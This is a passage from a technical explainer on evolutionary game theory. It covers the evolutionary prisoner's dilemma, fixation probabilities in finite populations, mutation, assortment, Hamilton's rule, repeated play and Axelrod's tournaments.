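x(1 − x)(f_D − f_C)² / (average fitness)

The numerator is the variance in fitness. At x = 0.5 in the running example, the variance is 0.5625, and dividing it by the average fitness of 2.25 gives 0.25, which matches the earlier figure for the gain from the change in the mix. *Maternal-Offspring Interactions* derives the same ratio, variance divided by average fitness, as the whole change in average fitness when a gene's environment stays the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other members of the population are part of the environment, so selection changes the environment too.

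Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, gives a short proof of the continuous version, in which the variance isn't divided by average fitness. He notes that the rest of the change vanishes only in special cases, such as when every type has constant fitness. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives a discrete version for types with fixed fitness and finds that, even then, the average is certain to rise only if mutation is very rare. For example, mutation can only lower the average fitness of a population made up entirely of the fittest type.

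According to Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, Fisher addressed the rest of the change in average fitness with separate terms for a deteriorating environment and for the effects of population density. Svensson and Connallon count the changing mix of types as one form of environmental change.

Biologists disagree about how much the narrower theorem is worth. Price was disappointed that it didn't establish more, and Baez reports that the mathematician Warren Ewens thought it fell short of the biological claim Fisher had made for it. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, replies that the direct effect of selection shows where evolution is heading. In his example, selfish individuals have more offspring than their peers, so selfishness spreads, and everyone then does worse because their neighbours are more selfish. Knowing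 that the population was better off with less selfishness would not help predict that selfishness would spread.

Gardner is right about direction, but we can't use the theorem to work out whether a population will be better or worse off afterwards. We need the average-payoff formula for that.

Baez suggests another way to interpret the variance. It equals the square of the speed at which the population's composition changes, on a scale that gives more weight to changes in rare types. For two types in continuous time, this squared speed is (dx/dt)² / [x(1 − x)]. A large variance therefore means rapid change, but not necessarily improvement.

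### Shares and numbers

We need actual offspring counts, including the baseline, to tell whether the population grows. With asexual reproduction, a population grows if average fitness is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Suppose the offspring counts are T = 1.6, R = 1.2, P = 0.8 and S = 0.5. An all-cooperator population grows by 20 per cent each generation, and an all-defector population shrinks by 20 per cent. If x is the fraction of cooperators, average fitness is 0.8 + 0.5x − 0.1x², which is above 1 only when x is more than about 0.44. The table shows a population that starts with 900 cooperators and 100 defectors.

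| Generation | Cooperators | Defectors | Total | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 1,295 | 659 | 1,954 | 0.663 |
| 8 | 972 | 1,340 | 2,312 | 0.420 |
| 10 | 568 | 1,628 | 2,196 | 0.258 |
| 15 | 45 | 1,054 | 1,099 | 0.041 |
| 18 | 6 | 586 | 592 | 0.011 |

The number of cooperators rises for five generations even though their share is falling, because each still leaves more than one offspring on average. The total population peaks in generation 8, when defectors are already in the majority. Defectors keep increasing until generation 11 and then decline too, so selection has turned a growing population into one heading for extinction.

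The order of the payoffs doesn't guarantee this outcome. Adding 0.2 to all four offspring counts would let an all-defector population hold steady, and adding 0.3 would let it grow by 10 per cent each generation. The running example with F0 = 0 has P = 1, so defectors exactly replace themselves.

Svensson and Connallon analyze a continuous model in which both types compete for resources as crowding increases. Unless the population goes extinct, it eventually reaches a size at which births balance deaths, whether one type wins or both survive. Individuals then exactly replace themselves on average in every case, so average fitness no longer shows which population is better off. The number of individuals that the environment supports may be a better measure.

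*Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* reports a yeast experiment that measured population size directly. When cheaters, cells that did not contribute to a shared resource, could invade a population of cooperators, the population did not collapse. Its equilibrium size was less than 10 per cent below that of cooperators alone. A small fraction of cooperators survived and could support the rest, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma cooperators vanish. But the cheaters also did harm that the population's size did not show. They made the population less resilient, so a smaller shock could push it past the point from which it would recover.

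### The Moloch interpretation

In *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, a LessWrong forum post, Jonah Wilberg uses this model to interpret Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander used Moloch, the name of an ancient god, for competition that forces everyone to give up something they value. Wilberg argues that the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma captures this and the ordinary one doesn't, because only in the evolutionary version can players die out or be replaced by competitors. Companies that pay fair wages, for example, lose out to companies that don't. He equates the all-defector population with Alexander's end point, where "human ingenuity cannot possibly figure out a way to make things any worse". He also equates universal defection with two futures that Alexander feared, in which an AI turns everything into paperclips or emulated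 human minds compete in a very fast economy, because in each a single measure of success displaces every other value. He accepts that cooperation sometimes increases in the real world, but suggests that this may be a temporary effect of plentiful resources.

If "worse" means a lower average payoff, the claim about the end state is true of the running example but not of every prisoner's dilemma. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2.5 and S = 0, a population of all defectors averages 2.5, while one with a third cooperators averages 2.33. A population that starts with equal numbers of each type averages 2.38 at the start and 2.5 at the end. The all-defector state has the lowest average of any mix only if T + S is at least 2P. The weaker claim that all defectors do worse than all cooperators holds in every prisoner's dilemma.

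The AI scenarios are harder to test because they don't specify values for T, R, P and S. The paperclip scenario also fits the model less well than the scenario of competing companies, because a single AI could pursue one goal at the expense of everything else without any population of cooperators and defectors, or any selection between them.

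## When the population ends with a single type

In a prisoner's dilemma, the share of cooperators, x, stops changing only at the rest points x = 0 and x = 1. At both points the population is monomorphic, meaning everyone is the same type.

A population of cooperators persists only as long as it contains no defectors. If even one individual in a million defects, then under the rule defectors spread until the share of cooperators is close to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls the all-cooperator state an unstable equilibrium. The all-defector state is stable, because if a few cooperators are added, their share shrinks back toward zero.

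### Approaching zero without reaching it

If the population starts with both types, the share of cooperators never reaches exactly zero, because the fitness-proportional rule multiplies it by a positive number in every generation. Cooperators vanish in this model in the sense that their share eventually falls below any positive number.

Multiplying the cooperator share by the population size gives the number of cooperators it implies in a real population. In the running example with F0 = 1, a population that starts evenly split has a cooperator share of 0.0012 after 11 generations and 0.0006 after 12. In a population of 1,000, those shares correspond to 1.2 and 0.6 cooperators. In a population of a million, the number stays above 1 until generation 22. Cooperators last only about ten generations longer in the larger population because their share roughly halves each generation once they are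 rare, and ten halvings divide it by about a thousand.

A computer may still round the share to exactly zero. Standard floating-point arithmetic can't store positive numbers below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, and with F0 = 0 the share falls below that limit in generation 12. With F0 = 1, falling that low takes more than a thousand generations.

The same limitation causes a worse problem when defectors are rare. The largest number below 1 that standard arithmetic can store is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. If defectors start at a share of 10⁻¹⁷, a program that stores only x, like the earlier procedure, will round x to 1, and defectors will never spread. Storing the defectors' share as well, or the odds, avoids this.

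### Rounding to whole individuals

Nashpy's procedure for rounding to whole individuals in every generation, which its documentation credits to Garrison Greenwood's *On the Study of Human Cooperation via Computer Simulation* (2019), has three steps:

1. Multiply each type's share by the population size N and round the result to the nearest whole number.
2. Add up the rounded numbers and compare the total with N.
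3. If the total is too high, subtract one from each of the types that rounding raised the most, until the total is right. If it is too low, add one to each of the types that rounding lowered the most.

The documentation prints the first step as floor(Nx − ½), where "floor" means rounding down, but the minus sign should be a plus. To round 37.2 to the nearest whole number, we add a half and round down, which gives 37. Subtracting a half instead gives 36, so the printed formula assigns every type one individual too few. Reznik published the same procedure for compressing data in *Quantization of Discrete Probability Distributions* (2010), nine years before Greenwood, with a plus sign in the formula.

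With two types, the third step hides the mistake. If the exact numbers are 37.2 and 62.8, the printed formula gives 36 and 62. The total is two short of 100, so the third step adds one to each type, which gives the correct 37 and 63. With three types of 33.3 each, the formula gives 32, 32 and 32, which is four short. Adding one to each type brings the population only to 99.

Even with the right formula, rounding can stop selection. If a type's number would change by less than half an individual in one generation, rounding cancels the change. The next generation then starts from the same numbers, so the population stops changing.

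Suppose N = 100, F0 = 100 and half the population cooperates. Cooperators have a fitness of 101.5 and defectors 103, so the rule gives 49.6 cooperators in the next generation, which rounds back to 50. Every other mixture also stays the same, because the change before rounding is never more than about 0.38 of an individual. In a population of 1,000 with the same baseline, the number of cooperators falls from 500 but stops at 50.

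A smaller baseline doesn't necessarily remove the last cooperator. With F0 = 1, a population of 1,000 that starts evenly split has one cooperator left in generation 12 and in every later generation. This cooperator has 0.5007 successors under the rule, which rounds up to 1. Similarly, a single defector among 999 cooperators has 1.4994 successors, which rounds down to 1. Rounding therefore makes a population of cooperators look safe from a lone defector, but two defectors would become three and eventually replace all but the one cooperator that rounding preserves. With F0 = 0, the lone cooperator disappears and the lone defector spreads.

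Nashpy's *Use discrete replicator dynamics* includes an example of freezing, though the page doesn't mention it. The payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, which make a snowdrift game with an equilibrium at half cooperators. The unrounded population reaches this equilibrium, but the rounded population of 100 starts with 20 cooperators and stops at 48.

Rounding is harmless for displaying results, but we can't use a rounded simulation to determine whether a type dies out. That requires a model in which reproduction depends on chance.

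### Two models with chance

Wright–Fisher sampling, as described earlier, draws a parent for each newcomer independently and in proportion to fitness. If i of the N individuals now cooperate, each newcomer is a cooperator with probability

p = i f_C / [i f_C + (N − i) f_D]

where f_C and f_D are the fitnesses for a finite population, which leave out self-play. The number of cooperators in the next generation then has a binomial distribution with N draws, and its mean is Np. The fitness-proportional rule keeps this mean and ignores the variation around it.

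In the Moran process, where individuals reproduce one at a time in proportion to their fitness, each offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. The number of cooperators rises by one if a cooperator reproduces and a defector dies, which happens with probability

T⁺ = p × (N − i)/N

It falls by one if a defector reproduces and a cooperator dies, which happens with probability

T⁻ = (1 − p) × i/N

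Otherwise it stays the same. About N steps correspond to one generation.

Wright–Fisher sampling fits this population because all its members reproduce together and then die. It is also faster to simulate than the Moran process. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses it for that reason, and calls the Moran process prohibitively inefficient for simulations. Theorists often prefer the Moran process for exact calculations because the number of cooperators changes by at most one per step.

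The Wright–Fisher and Moran processes can differ a great deal over a single update. In a population of five with one cooperator and F0 = 1, the cooperator has a fitness of 1 and each defector has a fitness of 3, so p is 1/13. Under Wright–Fisher sampling, the next generation has no cooperators with probability (12/13)⁵, or 0.67. Under the Moran process, the cooperator disappears in the next step with probability 12/13 × 1/5, or 0.18.

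### Why one type must take over

Without mutation, a monomorphic population stays monomorphic, because every newcomer has the same type as its parent. A mixed population can't stay mixed forever. Under Wright–Fisher sampling, the probability that all N newcomers are of the same type is

pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of the N offspring is independently a defector with probability p, the next generation is all one type with probability pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ. This is smallest when p is one half, where it equals 2/2ᴺ. So whatever the fitnesses are, a mixed population has at least that probability of becoming all one type in the next generation. The probability that the population is still mixed after n generations is at most (1 − 2/2ᴺ)ⁿ, which tends to zero. One type therefore takes over the whole population with probability 1, an event biologists call fixation.

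The Moran process needs a slightly different argument. If fitnesses are positive, then from any mixture there is some chance that a defector reproduces and a cooperator dies at every step until no cooperators remain. Because there are finitely many mixtures, one of them has the smallest such chance. A mixed population faces at least that chance again and again, so it eventually ends with a single type. Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, gives a more intuitive reason, which is that everyone alive eventually descends from a single ancestor and so has that ancestor's type.

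The proof doesn't give a useful estimate of how long fixation takes. For N = 1,000, the bound of 2/2ᴺ is about 10⁻³⁰¹ per generation, but in a prisoner's dilemma selection leads to fixation far sooner than this bound suggests. In the running example with F0 = 1 and an even start, the last cooperator in a population of 1,000 usually dies between generations 9 and 15. By generation 18 the expected number of cooperators is about 0.01, so at most about one population in a hundred still contains any.

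### The fixation formula

Let φ(i) be the probability that cooperators eventually take over a Moran population that now has i of them. After one step there are i + 1, i or i − 1 cooperators, so

φ(i) = T⁺φ(i + 1) + (1 − T⁺ − T⁻)φ(i) + T⁻φ(i − 1)

Rearranging gives

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = (T⁻/T⁺) × [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)]

The factors for who dies cancel, so T⁻/T⁺ = f_D/f_C. Each extra cooperator therefore adds more to the probability of success than the one before, by a factor of f_D/f_C.

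We know that φ(0) = 0 and φ(N) = 1, so the N increments add up to 1. The first increment is φ(1), and each later one is φ(1) times a product of fitness ratios. Hence

φ(1) = 1 / (1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂⋯r_{N−1})

where r_i is f_D/f_C when there are i cooperators. The last increment is the probability that a lone defector takes over from N − 1 cooperators. It equals φ(1) times the product of all the ratios.

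For N = 5 and F0 = 1, the calculation looks like this:

| Cooperators, i | f_C | f_D | f_D/f_C | Product of ratios so far | Probability that cooperators take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 4 | 2.29 | 6.86 | 0.080 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 | 13.71 | 0.218 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 6 | 1.85 | 25.32 | 0.493 |

The four products add up to 48.89, so a lone cooperator takes over with probability 1/49.89, or 0.020. A lone defector takes over with probability 25.32/49.89, or 0.507. If the two types had equal fitness, each of the five individuals would be equally likely to become the common ancestor, so a lone individual of either type would take over with probability 0.2.

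Although a lone defector has a fitness of 6 and the cooperators have a fitness of 3.25, it fails about half the time because it can die before it reproduces.

In a large population its chances are lower still:

| Population size, N | Lone cooperator takes over | Lone defector takes over | Neutral type, 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.507 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.0014 | 0.408 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 6 × 10⁻²³ | 0.340 | 0.01 |
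| Very large | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |

The limit of one third follows from a short argument. While defectors are rare, they have a fitness of F0 + T = 6 and cooperators have F0 + R = 4, so when the number of defectors changes, it rises with probability 0.6 and falls with probability 0.4. Let e be the probability that a lone defector's descendants die out. Either the defector dies first, or it becomes two defectors whose lines must both die out. So

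e = 0.4 + 0.6e²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and 2/3 applies when defectors have the advantage. A lone defector therefore succeeds one time in three. In general, its chance of success is (T − R)/(F0 + T), which is 0.14 for F0 = 9 and 0.02 for F0 = 100.

The probability that ten defectors all fail is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent. The deterministic rule therefore predicts the outcome poorly when a large population has a single defector, but well once it has a few dozen.

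These figures are for the Moran process, and Wright–Fisher sampling favours defectors more strongly. Solving its equations for N = 5 gives a lone cooperator a 0.001 probability of taking over and a lone defector a 0.74 probability. In a very large population, a lone defector takes over with probability 0.58, compared with 0.33 in the Moran process. Chance matters more in the Moran process because luck affects how long individuals live as well as how many offspring they leave.

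In the running example with F0 = 1, the products in the Moran formula become too large for standard arithmetic when N is about 1,400. Starting from the defectors' side avoids this because the ratios there are all below 1.

Small rounding errors can also add up. In *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, Chalub and Souza (2025) tried the exact formula on a symmetric four-player game in which two equally common types must each have a fixation probability of one half. As N grew, their programs gave a probability approaching zero, while an approximate formula gave one half. *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Hindersin, Wu and colleagues, 2019) compares the accuracy and speed of several ways to calculate fixation probabilities and times.

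### What population size changes

Taylor and colleagues say that selection favours one type replacing another if a lone individual of the first type takes over with a probability above the neutral value, 1/N, and opposes it if the probability is below 1/N. They say that selection favours invasion if a lone individual has higher fitness than the others around it. A type can meet only one of these conditions. For example, it might be at a disadvantage when alone but do so well once it is common that its overall chance of taking over is still above 1/N.

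Applying both tests to each type gives eight possible outcomes in finite populations. The infinite-population model has only three: one type dominates, both persist, or the winner depends on the starting proportions.

Taylor and colleagues proved that if T > R, P > S and T > S, selection favours defectors and opposes cooperators on both tests at every population size. The usual payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma satisfies all three conditions. The result again does not require R > P.

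In other games, population size can matter even when it seems irrelevant. In one of their examples, an individual of either type earns 3 from meeting an A and 1 from meeting a B. An A could be a cooperator that helps others without lowering its own payoff. In an infinite population the two types do equally well, so neither spreads. In a population of N, a lone A takes over with probability 1/(2N) and a lone B with probability 3/(2N). The lone A is less likely to take over because it has no other A to help it, while every B can benefit from its help.

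This disadvantage shrinks as the population grows, but it acts for longer before one type takes over. So a lone A's chance of taking over is half the neutral benchmark in a population of ten or ten million.

### When the finite and infinite models agree

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, compared simulations of a prisoner's dilemma with the continuous equations. They used the donation game with b = 1, c = 0.5 and a selection strength of 0.9, starting with 10 per cent defectors. They ran both the Moran process and a copying process in which a randomly chosen individual compares its payoff with another's. It adopts the other's type with a probability of one half if they earn the same, a higher probability if the other earns more, and a lower probability if the other earns less.

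With 200 individuals, the Moran simulation closely followed the deterministic, continuous equation that divides by average fitness, and the copying simulation closely followed the one that doesn't. Defectors took over much faster in the Moran process. In both cases, the difference between the simulated average and the equation's prediction shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, and so did the variance between runs.

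A finite-population model and the continuous equation may agree over a few generations but disagree about the final outcome. *The frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model* (2011), an earlier paper by Chalub and Souza, found that the continuous equation follows the most likely state of a large population rather than its average state, with an error that grows over time. Chalub and Souza later asked when the Moran process and the continuous equation also agree about the long run. They let the population grow while selection weakens, with selection weakening slowly enough that it still has more influence than chance.

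When one type dominates the game, the models give the same result for large populations. From any starting share of cooperators below 1, the probability that they take over tends to zero as the population grows. The population size needed to make that probability small depends on the baseline. With F0 = 100 and equal numbers of each type at the start, cooperators take over about 32 per cent of the time in a Moran population of 100, but only about 0.03 per cent of the time in a population of 1,000. Rounding froze every mixture in the population of 100, but neither that result nor the deterministic decline describes a population of this size well.

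The models also agree when the winner depends on the start, except that at the dividing line each type wins half the time.

In a finite population one type must eventually take over, even when the continuous equation predicts that both persist. Chalub and Souza found that in such cases two-player games agree with the equation only if the balance is at exactly one half. If it is anywhere else, the type that is more common at the balance almost always takes over. In the earlier snowdrift game with S = 2, the balance is at one third cooperators, so in a large population cooperators would almost certainly disappear.

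But nobody would see this happen in a large population. With 1,000 individuals and F0 = 1, the wait would be longer than 10²⁰ generations. For such games, the infinite model better predicts what we could observe, although it is wrong about the eventual outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the finite and infinite models agree on the outcome, because selection pushes every mixture towards all defectors.

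### Mutation

Now suppose that each offspring has a small probability u of being the other type. Neither monomorphic state can last, because a population of defectors keeps producing a few cooperators and a population of cooperators keeps producing a few defectors. The update rule becomes

x' = [(1 − u)x f_C + u(1 − x)f_D] / (average fitness)

When cooperators are rare, selection multiplies their share by about q(0), the fitness ratio at x = 0, and mutation adds about u. The share stops changing when x = q(0)x + u, which gives

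x ≈ u / [1 − q(0)]

Population geneticists call this mutation–selection balance. In the running example with F0 = 1, q(0) is one half, so the share of cooperators settles at about 2u. With u = 0.01, the exact share is 2.02 per cent. A larger baseline weakens selection, so more cooperators remain, about 10u with F0 = 9. With F0 = 0, a cooperator among defectors leaves no offspring, so nearly all cooperators are new mutants and their share is close to u.

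The formula fails when P = S, because q(0) is then 1. Selection against rare cooperators depends on their chance of meeting each other, and the balance is near

x ≈ √[u(F0 + P)/(T − R)]

With F0 = 1 and u = 0.001, raising S from 0 to 1 increases this from 0.2 per cent to about 3 per cent.

A population of cooperators has no such balance near x = 1, because the mutants that appear there have the advantage. With F0 = 1 and u = 0.001, a population that starts with only cooperators is half defectors after about 15 generations.

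In a finite population, the number of cooperators fluctuates around the balance. With N = 1,000 and u = 0.001 in the same example, there are about two cooperators on average, and under Wright–Fisher sampling roughly 18 per cent of generations have none. A generation without cooperators is therefore not evidence that they have disappeared permanently, unless we know there is no mutation or migration.

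If mutations are so rare that one type takes over or dies out before the next mutant appears, the population is nearly always monomorphic. *Cost-effective external interference for promoting the evolution of cooperation* uses this simplification to model the population as jumping between monomorphic states at rates that depend on fixation probabilities. With two types and equal mutation rates, the fraction of time that everyone cooperates is a lone cooperator's fixation probability divided by the sum of both types' fixation probabilities. For the Moran process with N = 5 and F0 = 1, this is 0.020/(0.020 + 0.507), or about 3.8 per cent. With N = 10 it is 0.34 per cent.

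## Checking for non-random meeting, repeated play and spatial structure

Cooperators can survive even when the payoffs in every encounter satisfy T > R > P > S. The proof that they vanish relies on the two types' average payoffs, which also depend on who meets whom and how often. To check the prediction, we can work out the effective game, the payoff table that would give the two types the same average payoffs if they met at random and played once. If the effective payoffs keep the prisoner's dilemma order, cooperators vanish. If T > R, P > S or both are reversed, the earlier results for snowdrift games, stag hunts and games that favour cooperators apply instead.

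This test also works if only part of the population turns over at each step. Escobedo and Laruelle (2013) found in *Emergence of cooperation in heterogeneous population* that single-type populations in such a model are stable under the same conditions as in continuous time, as long as the steps are short enough to keep each type's share between 0 and 1.

### Non-random meeting

Suppose that a fraction r of each individual's encounters are with its own type, and the rest are with random members of the population. This can happen because relatives live near each other, or because individuals prefer partners like themselves. The fitnesses become

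f_C = F0 + rR + (1 − r)[xR + (1 − x)S]

f_D = F0 + rP + (1 − r)[xT + (1 − x)P]

When cooperators are very rare, a defector earns about P, and a cooperator earns about rR + (1 − r)S. Cooperators therefore spread if

r > (P − S)/(R − S)

When defectors are very rare, a cooperator earns about R, and a defector earns about rP + (1 − r)T. Defectors therefore decline if

r > (T − R)/(T − P)

In the running example these thresholds are 1/3 and 1/2. Cooperators vanish if r is below 1/3, and defectors vanish if it is above 1/2. In between, both types persist, and the population settles at

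x* = (3r − 1)/(1 − r)

Marshall, in *On the Suitability of the 2 x 2 Games*, gives the example of r = 5/12, which leads to three cooperators for every four defectors. At that ratio, two thirds of a cooperator's partners are cooperators, compared with a quarter of a defector's, and both types earn 2 on average.

The effective game has the same R and P as the original. S becomes rR + (1 − r)S because meetings with other cooperators replace some of a cooperator's meetings with defectors. Similarly, T becomes rP + (1 − r)T because meetings with other defectors replace some of a defector's meetings with cooperators. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) uses a transformed payoff table of this kind.

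| r | Effective T | R | P | Effective S | Effective game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperators vanish |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperators vanish |
| 5/12 | 3.33 | 3 | 1 | 1.25 | Snowdrift | Both persist |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 | Cooperation dominates | Defectors vanish |

The two thresholds can also come in the opposite order. With Marshall's other payoffs, T = 6, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, rare cooperators spread only if r is above 0.4, but rare defectors decline if r is above 0.25. Between those values the effective game is a stag hunt. At r = 0.3, cooperators take over if they start above 5/7 of the population and vanish if they start below it. The order depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator (T − R) or against a defector (P − S). If T − R is larger, as in the running example, both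 types persist over some range of r. If it is smaller, there is a range of r where the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators.

*Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (2015) describes the same pattern for a broader class of cooperative dilemmas. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection is the only ESS below the lower threshold, and cooperation is the only ESS above the upper one.

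### Hamilton's rule

In the donation game, P − S and T − R both equal c, while R − S and T − P both equal b. The two thresholds are therefore the same, and cooperators spread at every x if

rb > c

This is Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. In his version r is relatedness, which Marshall describes as the probability that the recipient carries a copy of the donor's gene for helping, beyond the gene's frequency in the population. If nine tenths of the population carry the gene, two random individuals will usually share it, but their relatedness is still zero.

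The rule can give the wrong answer for other prisoner's dilemmas, because their costs and benefits may not be additive. In the running example, we might take the cost of cooperating to be P − S = 1 and the benefit to be T − P = 4, so the rule predicts cooperation whenever r is above 1/4. But at r = 0.3, cooperators vanish. If the costs and benefits were additive, two cooperators would each earn P − 1 + 4 = 4, but they earn only 3. Marshall therefore recommends calculating this difference, which biologists call the synergistic effect, before using any payoff table to study relatives. It is −1 here and zero in the donation game.

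Non-random meeting also changes which mixture has the highest average payoff. In the earlier example with T = 8, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, random meeting gives the highest average when three quarters of the population cooperates. As r rises, there are fewer mixed pairs, and once r reaches 1/2 the average is highest at full cooperation. But defectors can invade a population of cooperators until r reaches 5/7, so when r is between 1/2 and 5/7, selection moves the population away from the mixture with the highest average payoff.

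### Measuring r

One can detect non-random meeting by recording the partners of cooperators and defectors. Under the model above, a cooperator's partner is a cooperator with probability r + (1 − r)x, and a defector's is a cooperator with probability (1 − r)x. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives r. In a well-mixed population of N individuals, this difference should be close to zero if N is large and slightly negative, −1/(N − 1), if N is small, because no individual can meet itself.

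A single measurement of r may not be enough, because r can change as the population evolves. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) quotes the objection that Hamilton's rule may correctly give the direction of selection today without predicting the long-run result, because that prediction also requires knowing how r changes.

Living in groups does not guarantee that r is above zero either. In *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model* (2024), individuals form new groups at random in every generation. With asexual reproduction, the update rule is the same as for a donation game in a well-mixed population with a baseline of 1, and cooperation cannot spread. Some groups contain more cooperators than others by chance, but on average cooperators have the same number of cooperators as companions as defectors do.

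### Repeated play

If individuals again meet at random but each pair plays ten rounds instead of one, a type can respond to its partner's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies its partner's previous move.

Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. Against a player that always defects, tit-for-tat earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. The defector earns 5 + 9 = 14. Two defectors earn 10 each.

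| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 10 |

Each round is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the ten-round game is a stag hunt, since 30 is more than 14 and 10 is more than 9. If x now stands for the share of tit-for-tat players, the earlier formula puts the dividing line at

x* = (10 − 9) / [(10 − 9) + (30 − 14)] = 1/17

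or about 6 per cent. Above that share, the fitness-proportional rule that removed cooperators from the one-round game removes defectors instead. With F0 = 0, tit-for-tat rises from 10 per cent of the population to 31 per cent after ten generations and 99 per cent after twenty. If it starts at 5 per cent, it dies out.

For n rounds the dividing line is 1/(2n − 3), which is 1/3 for three rounds and 1/197 for a hundred. With only two rounds, a defector earns as much against a tit-for-tat player as another tit-for-tat player does, so tit-for-tat cannot increase its share of the population. The same formula holds if matches vary in length, with n as the average number of rounds, provided that neither type can know in advance which round will be last.

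### The stability of always defecting

A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses the first round and never makes up the loss, however many rounds there are. A population of defectors is therefore stable, although fewer tit-for-tat players are needed to overturn it as matches get longer. Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, studied all strategies that a machine with finitely many internal states can play, with a small deduction from the payoff for each state. Always defecting was the only single strategy that was stable against every small invasion. But its resistance disappeared in the limit as players became more patient and the deduction per state approached zero. A strategy that cooperates until its partner defects, and then defects forever, could take over starting from populations arbitrarily close to all defectors.

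A little non-random meeting can let rare tit-for-tat players spread among defectors. With the ten-round payoffs, they spread if r is above (10 − 9)/(30 − 9), or 1/21, compared with 1/3 for cooperators who play once. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, reach the same conclusion for a general model that combines the two mechanisms. They find that reciprocity alone may be an ESS but cannot invade a population of defectors, and that a small amount of reciprocity can greatly lower the relatedness that cooperation needs. In the ten-round example, tit-for-tat does better than defection at every x once r is above 1/21, so the effective game is no longer a stag hunt.

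### Adding unconditional cooperators

Tit-for-tat is less stable than it appears from the table. Suppose some individuals always cooperate. They earn 30 with each other and with tit-for-tat players, so when there are no defectors, selection favors neither cooperative type. Chance can then change their shares in a small population.

Unconditional cooperators earn 0 against a defector over ten rounds, and the defector earns 50. If t is the share of tit-for-tat players and the rest cooperate unconditionally, a rare defector earns

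14t + 50(1 − t) = 50 − 36t

This is more than 30 if t is below 5/9, so defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators make up more than 4/9 of the population.

The outcome then depends on how much tit-for-tat remains. If the population starts with 30 per cent tit-for-tat, 69 per cent unconditional cooperators and 1 per cent defectors, and F0 = 0, defectors rise to about 54 per cent by generation 21. By then they have displaced most of the unconditional cooperators they were exploiting. Tit-for-tat then grows, the defectors die out, and the population ends with about 92 per cent tit-for-tat and 8 per cent unconditional cooperators. However, if tit-for-tat starts below 1/17, it does worse than the population average in every generation, and defectors take over regardless of the initial share of unconditional cooperators.

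Schlag found the same weakness in other strategies. He considered pairs of strategies that behave identically when they meet, although only one would retaliate against a defection. Selection cannot remove the one that would not retaliate, and its presence lets exploiters invade. Always defecting is the only equilibrium strategy that avoids this weakness, because it has no such counterpart.

### Axelrod's tournaments

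Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs submitted by entrants played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the running example. Tit-for-tat won both. After the second, which had 63 strategies, Axelrod simulated how the population would change if each strategy's share grew in proportion to its score against the current mixture. This is the fitness-proportional rule with no baseline and 63 types.

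By generation 50, the strategies that had finished in the bottom third of the tournament were almost gone. Harrington, an exploitative strategy that had placed eighth, grew for about 200 generations, then ran short of strategies to exploit and died out by generation 1,000. Its high placing was a poor guide to its long-run success because the tournament score measures only how well a strategy does against the original field. Tit-for-tat held the largest share throughout and was still growing faster than any other strategy at the end.

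The mix of entries also suited tit-for-tat. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the original programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's more elaborate version of it won about 31 per cent. The programs cooperated in 75 per cent of moves on average, partly because many entrants already knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament.

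When each move had a 1 per cent chance of coming out wrong, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting on each other and average 2.5 per round instead of 3, until another error interrupts them. In a field of 272 strategies without errors, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. These rankings come from play against a fixed field, not from selection, but they are a reason not to assume that tit-for-tat will be the type that replaces defectors.

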